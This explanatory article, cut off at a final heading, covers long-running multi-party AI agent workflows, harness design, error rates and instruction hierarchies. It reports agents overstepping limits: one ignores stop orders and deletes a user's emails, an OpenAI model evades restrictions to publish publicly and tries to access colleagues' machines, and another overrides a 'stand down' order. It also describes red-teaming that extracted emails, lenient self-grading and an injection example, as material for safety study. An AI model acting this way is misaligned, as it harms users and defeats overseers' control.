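# Long-running AI agent workflows with several parties: how they differ from short tasks, and when and how the agent should involve people

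## What a long-running, multi-party agent workflow is

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending email or changing database records. Most people first used AI models as chat programs, which answer a question and stop. Companies now also give agents long-running, multi-party workflows, which last for days or weeks, run across several computer systems, and depend on people who want different things and have different powers to decide. A typical example is bringing on a new supplier, which involves collecting documents, agreeing a contract, opening an account and checking bank details, and no single department can do it all.

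### The agent and the software around it

*A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chat programs by who keeps the work moving. In a chat, a person writes a request, reads the reply and decides what to do next. An agent reads the result of each action and chooses the next one itself.

The model produces text, and a second piece of software, the harness, turns that text into actions such as sending an email. The harness also gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do office, software and research work, describes the cycle these two parts follow. The harness assembles what the model needs to know, the model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model for its next decision. A long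 job can repeat this cycle thousands of times.

All that activity produces text, and a model can take only a limited amount of text, called its context window, into account at once. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, points out that even a window of a million tokens (word fragments) fills up, and that a new session starts blank unless something outside the model has kept a record. So the harness has to keep notes and logs, and it may save checkpoints from which the work can resume after a break.

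A poor record can lead to mundane mistakes. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes the lab's Hanna Petersson, who suspected that old orders had dropped out of the agent's context window, leaving it with no record of them. This would explain why it ordered too many gloves better than why it ordered an ingredient the café didn't need.

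A workflow is work done in stages whose results other people or systems rely on. A run is one execution of a workflow by an agent, from start to finish, including any pauses.

### Duration, systems and parties

Osmani distinguishes three meanings of "long-running": an agent may reason over many dependent steps, run as a process that stays active for hours or days, or keep its memory across many tasks. Here, duration means the time elapsed from the first instruction to the last result. A workflow can last a long time without involving many systems or many parties with a say in the work.

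The rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, was a long workflow with one main party. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's model Claude translate its main code, 535,496 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. He tried the procedure on three files, then ran it on all 1,448. From then on, he read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When copies of Claude disrupted one another's work early on with version-control commands, he forbade those commands. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices, and he thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it.

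One person set the goal, gave the orders and decided when the work was finished, and the job never had to wait for another company's lawyer. He could compare the new program with the old one using an existing suite of about a million automatic checks. He merged the new code well before any numbered release, so his team could still correct it. The team has fixed all nineteen known regressions (things that had worked before and now broke).

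A refund, by contrast, may take only two minutes but involves three parties. A customer asks a shop's agent for money back, the agent checks the order, and a payment company returns the money. The customer wants the money, the shop wants to pay only valid claims, and the payment company needs to know that the shop authorised the transfer.

Visa, BILL and Billtrust have a live pilot with a similar structure. According to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*, BILL's agent pays an invoice that the buyer has already approved, using the supplier's online payment portal. Such portals have often required a person to type in the details. Much of the pilot's machinery deals with whose agent this is, which invoice it is authorized to pay, and how both sides can see that the payment went through. Even a single payment raises these questions when more than one company is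 involved.

The number of systems can also vary independently. In one task from WebArena, a set of working websites for testing agents, the agent plans a museum trip from reference pages and a map, then writes the route into a file in a software project. This task involves several systems but only one person who wants the result. With several systems, the agent has to keep their records consistent, and no single "undo" command covers them all.

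Workflows also run long for different reasons. Bun took 11 days because there was a lot to do. Work with several parties often takes a long time because someone has yet to answer. The Business Times' *The problem when your software supplier starts doing your job, too* describes Superunit, a company that sells completed employment checks. Its agents track down an employer, make calls that may be short, and then chase the reply.

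Xu and colleagues distinguish the length of a run from what they call persistence, which concerns when the agent's responsibility ends. In a run with many steps, that responsibility may end when the agent submits its result. An agent that keeps a service within agreed limits may need only a short run each week, but it remains responsible throughout the quarter.

### What counts as a stage

Every long job has steps, so a workflow needs something more than a long to-do list. Xu and colleagues sort digital work into five forms, according to what the requester hands over:

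- **Conversation:** the agent returns information, such as an answer about a contract.
- **Atomic action:** it makes one local change, such as correcting a field in a record.
- **Multi-step:** it combines dependent actions toward one objective, and only the final result counts.
- **Workflow:** the requester hands over the process as well. The agent carries the work through stages, each of which produces an output, decision or confirmation on which another stage or participant relies.
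- **Workspace:** the agent must also find out which files, records and applications matter in the first place.

That reliance is the test for a workflow stage, but one step using another's output is not enough to meet it. For example, Anthropic's Research system sends out search agents and then runs a separate step that uses their findings to add sources to the report. Xu and colleagues do not count these as workflow stages, because the requester wanted a well-sourced answer and would be just as well served by one produced another way. A required budget approval does count, because even a good forecast cannot take effect until the manager agrees. In practice, one can ask whether dropping or rearranging a stage would leave the people who depend on the work worse off.

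By that test, the port of Bun was multi-step work because any other procedure that produced the same tested program would have been acceptable, though Sumner uses the product name "dynamic workflows" for his loops of agents. The survey does not apply the test quite evenly. It places a slide-making system that moves from research to outline to slides at the workflow level, even though a person who wants good slides need not care about the outline. Such borderline cases probably matter little to someone designing an agent, but the clear cases matter a good deal because an agent can reach the right end state in them and still fail. CXBench, a test of customer service in regulated industries, counts a run as a false pass if the final state is correct but the agent skipped a required disclosure or never obtained consent.

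### An example: bringing on a supplier

Suppose a manufacturer has its agent bring on a new parts supplier. This is ordinary work, though the company and figures are made up. The run lasts 21 days and includes 60 consequential steps, meaning actions that change a record or commit someone to something. That is fewer than three a day, so the agent spends most of the run waiting. It works in email, the contract store, the accounting system and the payment system.

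The manufacturer is the deployer, the business that sets up and configures the agent. Its purchasing manager is the human operator, who supervises the run and can stop it or answer the agent's questions. The manager is also a principal, a party whose instructions the agent should follow, within limits. The finance and legal departments each have authority over part of the work, and the company has to decide how far that authority lets them give the agent orders. The supplier and its bank are outsiders. The agent deals with them and its actions affect them, but it does not take instructions from them.

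The agent first invites the supplier and collects its registration papers and bank details. It drafts a contract, passes the supplier's changes to the legal department, and files the signed version in the contract store. Finance relies on that version to set the payment terms in the accounting system. Before the first payment, the supplier's bank confirms that the account belongs to the supplier. Each of these steps is a workflow stage because someone later in the process depends on it, which isn't true of the drafts the agent writes before sending an email.

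The legal department's approval of the contract is an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait until a named person agrees. If the supplier insists on a term that the purchasing manager isn't allowed to accept, the agent passes the decision to someone with more authority, which is called an escalation. All of this rests on the scope of autonomy, the agreed record of what the agent may do, spend and access, how long it may do so, and when it must pause.

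The same agent works under very different conditions when it does a short task, such as totaling last month's invoices in a spreadsheet while the purchasing manager waits.

| | Short task with one party | Supplier run over 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watching | The person who asked, usually at the screen | Often nobody; the purchasing manager looks in, and finance and legal see their own part |
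| What can change meanwhile | Very little | Prices, staff, contract terms, bank details, company rules, even the model behind the agent |
| Who can give orders | The person who asked | The purchasing manager, and finance or legal where the company has given them that power; the supplier may try |
| What can be undone | Nearly everything, by discarding the file | Drafts and most internal records; a sent email stays sent, and a payment may be hard to recover |
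| How an error comes to light | The person reads the result and sees it | Often late and through somebody else, as a complaint, a rejected invoice or an audit finding |

When nobody can undo an action, another action may still offset it, as a refund offsets a payment, but only once somebody has noticed the error. Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco through an agent, Luna, which wrote an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it while one worker kept arriving late. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab asked it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the lab has also had to step in several times over labour law, because Luna did not reliably follow the rules unless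 employees watched for them.

### Similar work in 2026

ServiceNow already sells a product close to the supplier example. Its manual, *AI driven supplier onboarding using Now Assist for SLO*, describes agents that create onboarding tasks to suit the supplier's region and industry, while a supplier manager approves or rejects the result. It also describes an agent that compares the supplier's proof of bank account with the details the supplier submitted. The manual explains what the product is for but doesn't show how well it works.

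Financial companies in India, including KFintech, CRISIL and Home Credit, use procurement agents from Procol. The agents track suppliers' documents and expiry dates, request and compare quotations, and match invoices, while staff handle discrepancies and other exceptions. DQ Channels' *Procol automates Source-to-Pay as BFSI rethinks procurement* gives Procol's own figure of savings up to 10%, but no error rate.

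The Danish wholesaler Lemvigh-Müller uses agents to read the thousands of order confirmations that its suppliers send as emails and PDFs. SAP's *Driving touchless decisions across supply flows* (2026), a vendor's account, reports that more than 90% of them need no human handling and that matching accuracy is about 98%. Checking one confirmation is a short task, so a good rate over thousands of them is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a single 21-day run.

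The Stockholm café is better evidence on that point, although it is an experiment, and Mona has far wider powers than any sensible manufacturer would give a purchasing agent. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Euronews (2026), citing the lab, reported that it also interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire. Mona had more trouble keeping up with the other parties. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders, including one that a barista had to come in to receive at 5 a.m., according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

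By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (Kenh14, 2026), a Vietnamese report on the café that month, gives one reason. Mona had stopped ordering fresh food over the summer after seeing unsold pastries go to waste. It was still not ordering any in November, after Andon Labs had moved the agent from Google's Gemini to an OpenAI model. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. Customers can raise such problems with Mona through a telephone on the wall, but it kept answering with the opening hours.

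## Why agents fail more often as the work gets longer

The supplier run has 60 consequential steps, and the agent has the same chance *e* of making a mistake at each one. If the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, then the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a 60-step supplier run without a mistake about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). At an error rate of 0.1%, the figure rises to 94%. To complete 95% of runs without a mistake, the agent can make, on average, only one mistake in about 1,170 steps. Some mistakes do no harm, but a wrong digit in an account number can send the first payment to a stranger.

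Checks can help nearly as much as a far better model. If the agent still errs at 1% of steps but checks catch and repair 80% of those errors, uncorrected errors remain at 0.2% of steps, and the chance of completing all 60 steps without one is about 89% (0.998⁶⁰). The company can add such checks itself, for example by comparing the payment terms in the accounting system with the signed contract. The checks must run before anyone relies on the mistake, because finding the wrong digit after the payment doesn't undo the payment.

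The weak assumption in this calculation is that errors are independent. If the agent misreads the contract, then the payment terms, the first due date and the email announcing them to the supplier will all be wrong. Some suppliers are also harder to work with than others. Suppose half of them send clear paperwork and never cause a mistake, while the other half cause one at 2% of steps. The average error rate is still 1%, but 65% of runs are now free of errors because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. A run with a difficult supplier has only a 30% chance of being error-free. Checks can also fail along with the agent. A checker that reads the same forged letter may well reach the same wrong conclusion, so the 80% figure may not hold for the errors that matter most.

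### When one mistake leads to another

The error rate can also rise during a run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when answering without written reasoning. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, a model would take 69 turns to reach that point.

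Models may become less accurate over a long task because the text grows longer or because their own earlier mistakes affect later answers. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier answers with an invented one, varied the share of wrong answers in it, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Some models did worse at turn 100 even when the whole record was correct, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers grew, even in very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfectly accurate when the record was correct. The researchers suspect that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors.

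Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models that did not reason, removing old answers from the context helped, while telling them to check their work helped only partly. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

Agents that reason before they act are therefore probably less prone to this kind of decline, but they can still carry an old mistake forward. The test counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. In the supplier run, an agent that calculates correctly from the wrong payment terms still pays the wrong amount. The adding task also had one right answer and a plan supplied in advance, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world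 work.

### What time horizons measure

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to do it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

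The supplier run is therefore not a 21-day task in this sense, because an employee doing the same job would spend only part of those days working on it. METR also counts only work that is hard to split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single 1,000-hour task.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the arithmetic of independent steps to METR's data, treating each minute a human would need for a task as a step. He proposed that an agent has roughly the same chance of failing in each of these minutes, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing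 two days' work.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks of that length. Ord's rule, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts 80% success on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99% success on tasks of 51 seconds. METR measured the 80% horizon at 15 minutes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

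In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that allowed the risk to change, and for every model the risk appeared to fall as the task went on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that agents do better on very long tasks than a constant rate would suggest, and worse on short ones. Ord also pointed out that two curves that fit the data similarly well give 99% horizons (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time) that differ by a factor of 20, so neither is much use to a company that needs 99% reliability.

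Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the apparent fall in the error rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. In the mixture of tidy and difficult suppliers above, the share of clean runs drops only from 65% to 54% when runs grow from 60 steps to 120. If every step had an independent 1% chance of error, the share would drop from 55% to 30%. The agent appears to make fewer mistakes later on because most of the difficult runs have already gone wrong, even though the error rate within each run has not changed.

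Figures from METR fit this explanation. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao used such repeated attempts at the same task to study how the risk of failure changes during a task, which the curve doesn't show. In METR's first data release, the results for five leading models were inconsistent with a risk that stays level or falls, under assumptions that the data can't test. In the later release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. It is therefore still unclear whether an agent's risk of failing is higher or lower halfway through a task than at the start.

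In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks. It includes much longer tasks than the previous set, which could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

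The models did less well where the work called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems and its staff found none of the results useful. Estimates based on ordinary work inside AI companies are also much lower than those based on METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam used the companies' own data to estimate that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

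Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long its hired testers take, and an expert who knows the project may need a tenth of that time. The rest probably reflects the difference between self-contained, automatically scored tasks and work that depends on earlier conversations and other people. The supplier run depends on both, so a one-week horizon is poor evidence that an agent can complete it.

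### Lost instructions and outdated facts

An agent can carry out every command correctly and still do something its user has forbidden. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on her own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to," but it began deleting emails anyway. TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails, while Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted the entire inbox.

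According to Yue, whom the software developer Simon Willison quotes, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary to free space in the context window. The summary left out her instruction. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

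The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's account suggests that the test inbox never filled the context window. If so, those weeks were poor evidence of how the agent would handle the real inbox. The agent's errors there also didn't occur at a fixed rate, because once it lost one sentence, almost every later deletion was a mistake.

Suppose the purchasing manager tells the supplier agent on day 1 not to pay anything until the bank has confirmed the account. By day 20 the harness may have summarised the conversation several times, and any of those summaries could have left out the condition. A safer harness stores the condition outside the conversation and blocks any payment unless the bank's confirmation is on file, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the model remembering it.

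Facts go out of date even when the agent remembers them. If the supplier sends its bank details on day 4 and changes banks on day 12, an agent that relies on its day 4 notes will pay the old account on day 21. None of its steps counts as an error in the formula, because the details were right when the agent recorded them. The agent should note when and where it got each important fact, and check the source again just before acting on it. This may take a second for a price list, but for bank details it may mean asking the bank again and waiting another day.

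### What Anthropic's harnesses repaired

Anthropic has changed its harnesses for long programming jobs several times, and its reasons for the changes explain in some detail what goes wrong. In an early design, one agent turned a description of the program into a list of tasks, and a second agent worked through the list one feature at a time. At the end of a session, the second agent left files describing the state of the work and the next steps so that a fresh agent could continue.

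The fresh start mattered because some models lost track of the job as the context window filled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to wrap up work too early as it approached what it took to be its limit, a behaviour that Anthropic calls "context anxiety." Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent continued with a summarised history. The harness therefore used context resets, clearing the window completely and giving a new agent only the handoff files. Like compaction, a reset can lose information, because the new agent won't know about anything the files leave out.

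Another weakness was leniency. When agents graded their own work, they tended to praise it even where a person could see that it was mediocre. An engineer at the company therefore built a second harness with three agents:

- **Planner:** it expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
- **Generator:** it built the program in short stages, one feature at a time.
- **Evaluator:** it used the running program as a customer would, clicking through it and checking the database, and sent the work back if any score fell below a set minimum.

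Before each stage the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 such criteria.

The engineer asked both this harness and a single agent to build a program for making simple video games. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a game he could play, at more than 20 times the cost. The separate evaluator was also lenient by default. In early trials it found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments came close to his own.

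Newer models made some parts of the harness unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer finished early, so the engineer dropped the resets and relied on compaction to manage the context. He then tried cutting the harness back drastically, but he could not match the earlier results or tell which parts had mattered. After that he removed one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work and gave him another reason to simplify.

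| Part of the harness | Problem it addressed | With newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets and handoff files | Losing track of the job, finishing too early | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Separate stages, one feature at a time | Losing track of a large job | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | Starting without a specification and building too little | Kept |
| Separate evaluator | Leniency, features that only looked finished | Kept, but used after the build instead of after each stage |

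In a test of the simplified harness, Opus 4.6 spent over two hours building a music program without losing track. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. But the evaluator found that several central features appeared in the program without working. Even after a round of corrections, the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks that the model could already do reliably alone.

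These results come from one engineer building a handful of programs, and they only partly apply to the supplier run. An evaluator can compare the contract with the accounting system, but it has no running program to click through, and the result may depend on what a supplier or bank does next. Dropping resets also gives little evidence about whether summaries keep every instruction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* acknowledges that any choice of what to keep in the context window may discard something the agent needs later. That newer system keeps the full record of events outside the window, so the harness can fetch earlier parts and a run can resume after a crash. For the supplier agent, the record would preserve both the purchasing manager's exact words from day 1 and the old bank details, but the agent or its harness would still have to look up the manager's words at the right moment.

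### A more persistent model at OpenAI

A model that can work for longer can also keep trying for longer when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models tended to stop at an obstacle and return to the user, but this one often continued. By the same formula as for the supplier run, if each attempt has a 1% chance of leading to something nobody wanted, there is a 45% chance of this happening at least once in 60 attempts.

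In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and worked around technical restrictions to publish there. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

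Even an agent that remembers both instructions needs to know which one takes priority, so forgetting may have had nothing to do with this case. But OpenAI did find that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training specifically to improve this made the new model stay within its instructions for longer.

OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents. It built new tests from the incidents, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added an automatic monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. Its earlier controls had checked one action at a time, which misses harmful plans whose individual steps look harmless. In the supplier run, the agent may be allowed to move a payment date forward and to mark an invoice as ready, but doing both could release money before the bank has confirmed the account.

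OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a computing resource disappeared, and the model searched its owner's other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into other employees' machines. The test used known failures, and OpenAI graded the results of its own safeguards. OpenAI has since restored limited access, and in the first several weeks it saw no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards.

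## Settling who may instruct the agent and what it may do

The OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub had two sets of instructions and followed the wrong one. An agent that onboards a supplier receives many more sets of instructions, from colleagues, the supplier, documents and web pages, all as text. Before the run starts, the company has to decide whose instructions count, on which subjects, and how far the agent may go in carrying them out.

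### Listing the parties

The deployer first lists everyone who will send the agent something or be affected by its actions. It then marks which of them are principals, decides who has the final say on each subject, and records what each party may see. It decides this authority by subject because a single ranking by seniority, though simpler, would let the purchasing manager overrule the accounts clerk whose job is to check bank details.

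| Party | Principal? | May instruct the agent on | May see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Yes | Choice of supplier, price, timetable | Everything except full bank details |
| Finance | Yes | Payment terms, bank details, payments | Contract, invoices, bank details |
| Legal | Yes | Contract wording | Contract, registration papers, letters about either |
| Chief operating officer | Yes | Disputes between departments | Whatever the dispute concerns |
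| Supplier | No | Nothing | Its own papers and the drafts meant for it, but not rival quotes or the highest price the manufacturer would pay |
| Supplier's bank | No | Nothing | What it needs to confirm the account |

Outsiders can still ask for things. For example, the supplier can ask for three more days to return the contract, and the agent may agree if the purchasing manager has let it decide on extensions.

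### How Anthropic and OpenAI rank instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on whose instructions their models should follow. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, names three kinds of principal for Anthropic's model Claude: Anthropic, the deployer (which it calls the operator) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, with exceptions. For example, a deployer can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. A party's role in the conversation determines which kind of principal it is, so someone who builds an agent and then uses it can be both deployer and user.

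Claude should treat instructions as information when they come from sources that are not principals, such as other people, other companies' agents, documents and search results. If the supplier writes "please pay the deposit today," the agent has learned that the supplier wants a deposit and still has to check what finance decided. When Claude hands work to another copy of itself, known as a sub-agent, Claude acts as the sub-agent's deployer or user, and whatever the sub-agent sends back also counts as information.

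OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into levels, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

- **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override.
- **System:** further rules from OpenAI, which can differ between products or groups of users.
- **Developer:** the deployer's instructions.
- **User:** instructions from the people who use the product.
- **Guideline:** defaults that give way even to an implied wish. A request to talk like a pirate, for instance, overrides the default against swearing.
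- **No authority:** tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

The last level matters a great deal in the supplier run because the agent reads its mail through a tool, so an email from legal has no more authority than one from the supplier. Text read through a tool gains authority only if a higher-level instruction grants it, so the deployer has to say which messages the agent should obey. The deployer could tell the agent to accept legal's instructions only when legal enters them in the contract store, where staff have to log in.

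Giving authority to a source is risky if someone can tamper with it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company web page, where an attacker has added an order to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should question the order and ask the user before changing anything. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

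### When finance and legal disagree

Suppose finance tells the agent on day 9 to put a 60-day payment period into the contract. On day 10, legal tells it to keep the 30 days in the current draft, because the supplier has already accepted it. Finance decides payment terms and legal decides contract wording, so the payment period falls under both. The two departments have equal rank.

Under the Model Spec, both departments are users, and a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one at the same level. Legal's instruction would apply on day 10, and finance's would apply again if finance repeated its request on day 11. This rule is sensible when one person changes her mind, but it would settle a disagreement between two departments by which one wrote last.

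A good model might not apply the rule so mechanically. OpenAI also wants it to look for conflicts, settle them in line with the overall purpose of the work, and ask before a costly step if an instruction seems out of place. Under Askell and Carlsmith's looser rule, later instructions usually but not always take precedence. But neither document can specify how this manufacturer divides power between finance and legal, and the software may not even present them as separate people. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models through interfaces with a single "user" role, so they had to write each person's name into the text.

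The deployer therefore has to add rules of its own, such as these:

- Only the department that gave an instruction, or someone above it, can withdraw that instruction.
- If a subject belongs to two departments, the agent keeps the last version that both approved and doesn't send the contract for signature.
- If the departments can't agree, the agent sends both instructions, word for word, to the chief operating officer.

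Some companies might prefer the agent to follow the more cautious instruction in the meantime. That works when one department says to pay and the other says to wait, but not when the choice is between 30 days and 60, because neither is more cautious.

The dispute over the payment period is about who bears a cost, and the manufacturer has managers to settle that. The agent can help by setting out both cases fairly. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw, which could be a reason to let the agent decide. But Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules work better where mistakes are very serious or where people could exploit flexibility, and both are true of a contract with a payment clause. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants models to follow the chain of command even where some people would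 disagree with the result.

### How well agents keep to a ranking

Agents often fail at the easier task of telling their owner from a stranger. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, a chat server and the power to run commands on a computer. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's emails. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful.

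The team looked for failures and did not measure how often they occur. The agents had very few limits and could even rewrite their own instructions, so a careful company's agent should do better.

Yang and colleagues measured how conflicting requests affect models' accuracy. In their first test, the model receives requests from several invented employees, each with an authority level from 1 for an intern to 10 for a top executive. It has to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out, and a program checks the results against simple requirements such as a word limit. When requests conflicted, nearly every model carried them out less accurately. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 94% to 87%, while GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell only from 94% to 91%. The authority levels always determined whose request took priority, so a dispute between equals would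 probably be harder.

Yang and colleagues gave four models the table of parties and a procedure for resolving conflicts, with mixed results. Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points for Qwen3-30B, fell by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not clearly change for the other two. They also tried removing the lower-ranking requests before the model saw them. GPT-4o-mini improved by 15 points, but Qwen3-30B got no better and may have got worse, perhaps because the deleted requests contained useful background.

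Job titles can also mislead a model. Another version of the test gave the highest authority to the employee with the most junior title, and the instructions explained that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by nearly 7 points. The manufacturer's table also lets a clerk decide some things that a manager may not.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related conflict, between an agent's memory and its written procedures. The researchers added a sentence giving the procedures absolute precedence. GPT-OSS then followed the procedures in 90% of conflicts about permissions, up from 28%. The same sentence seemed to make a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, less likely to follow them on questions of fact. The researchers call such a ranking "a bias, not a guarantee." Even at 90%, the supplier agent would follow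 its memory of how it handled the last supplier instead of the current rules in one out of ten such conflicts.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that disobeyed an order although nobody was attacking it. The agent had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific order to "stand down" from installing a tool. After someone forwarded it material that made the tool look useful, it asked for permission and went ahead without waiting for the answer. It later explained that the benefits "surely" cancelled the order. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the order clearly did not stop it. The paper recommends that software enforce prohibitions, because a prohibition given in a message can always be overridden by another message.

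Agents can also defer too much. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), several agents chose between a correct plan and a flawed one that a colleague agent favoured. When the researchers told two of them that this colleague was highly experienced, the group chose the flawed plan in all ten trials, although the prompt also warned that authorities can be wrong. Without the remark about experience, the group never chose it. Ten trials is a small sample, but the difference is large. The supplier agent should accept legal's decision on the wording of a clause, but still check legal's belief that the supplier hasn't changed banks.

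### Keeping one party's information from another

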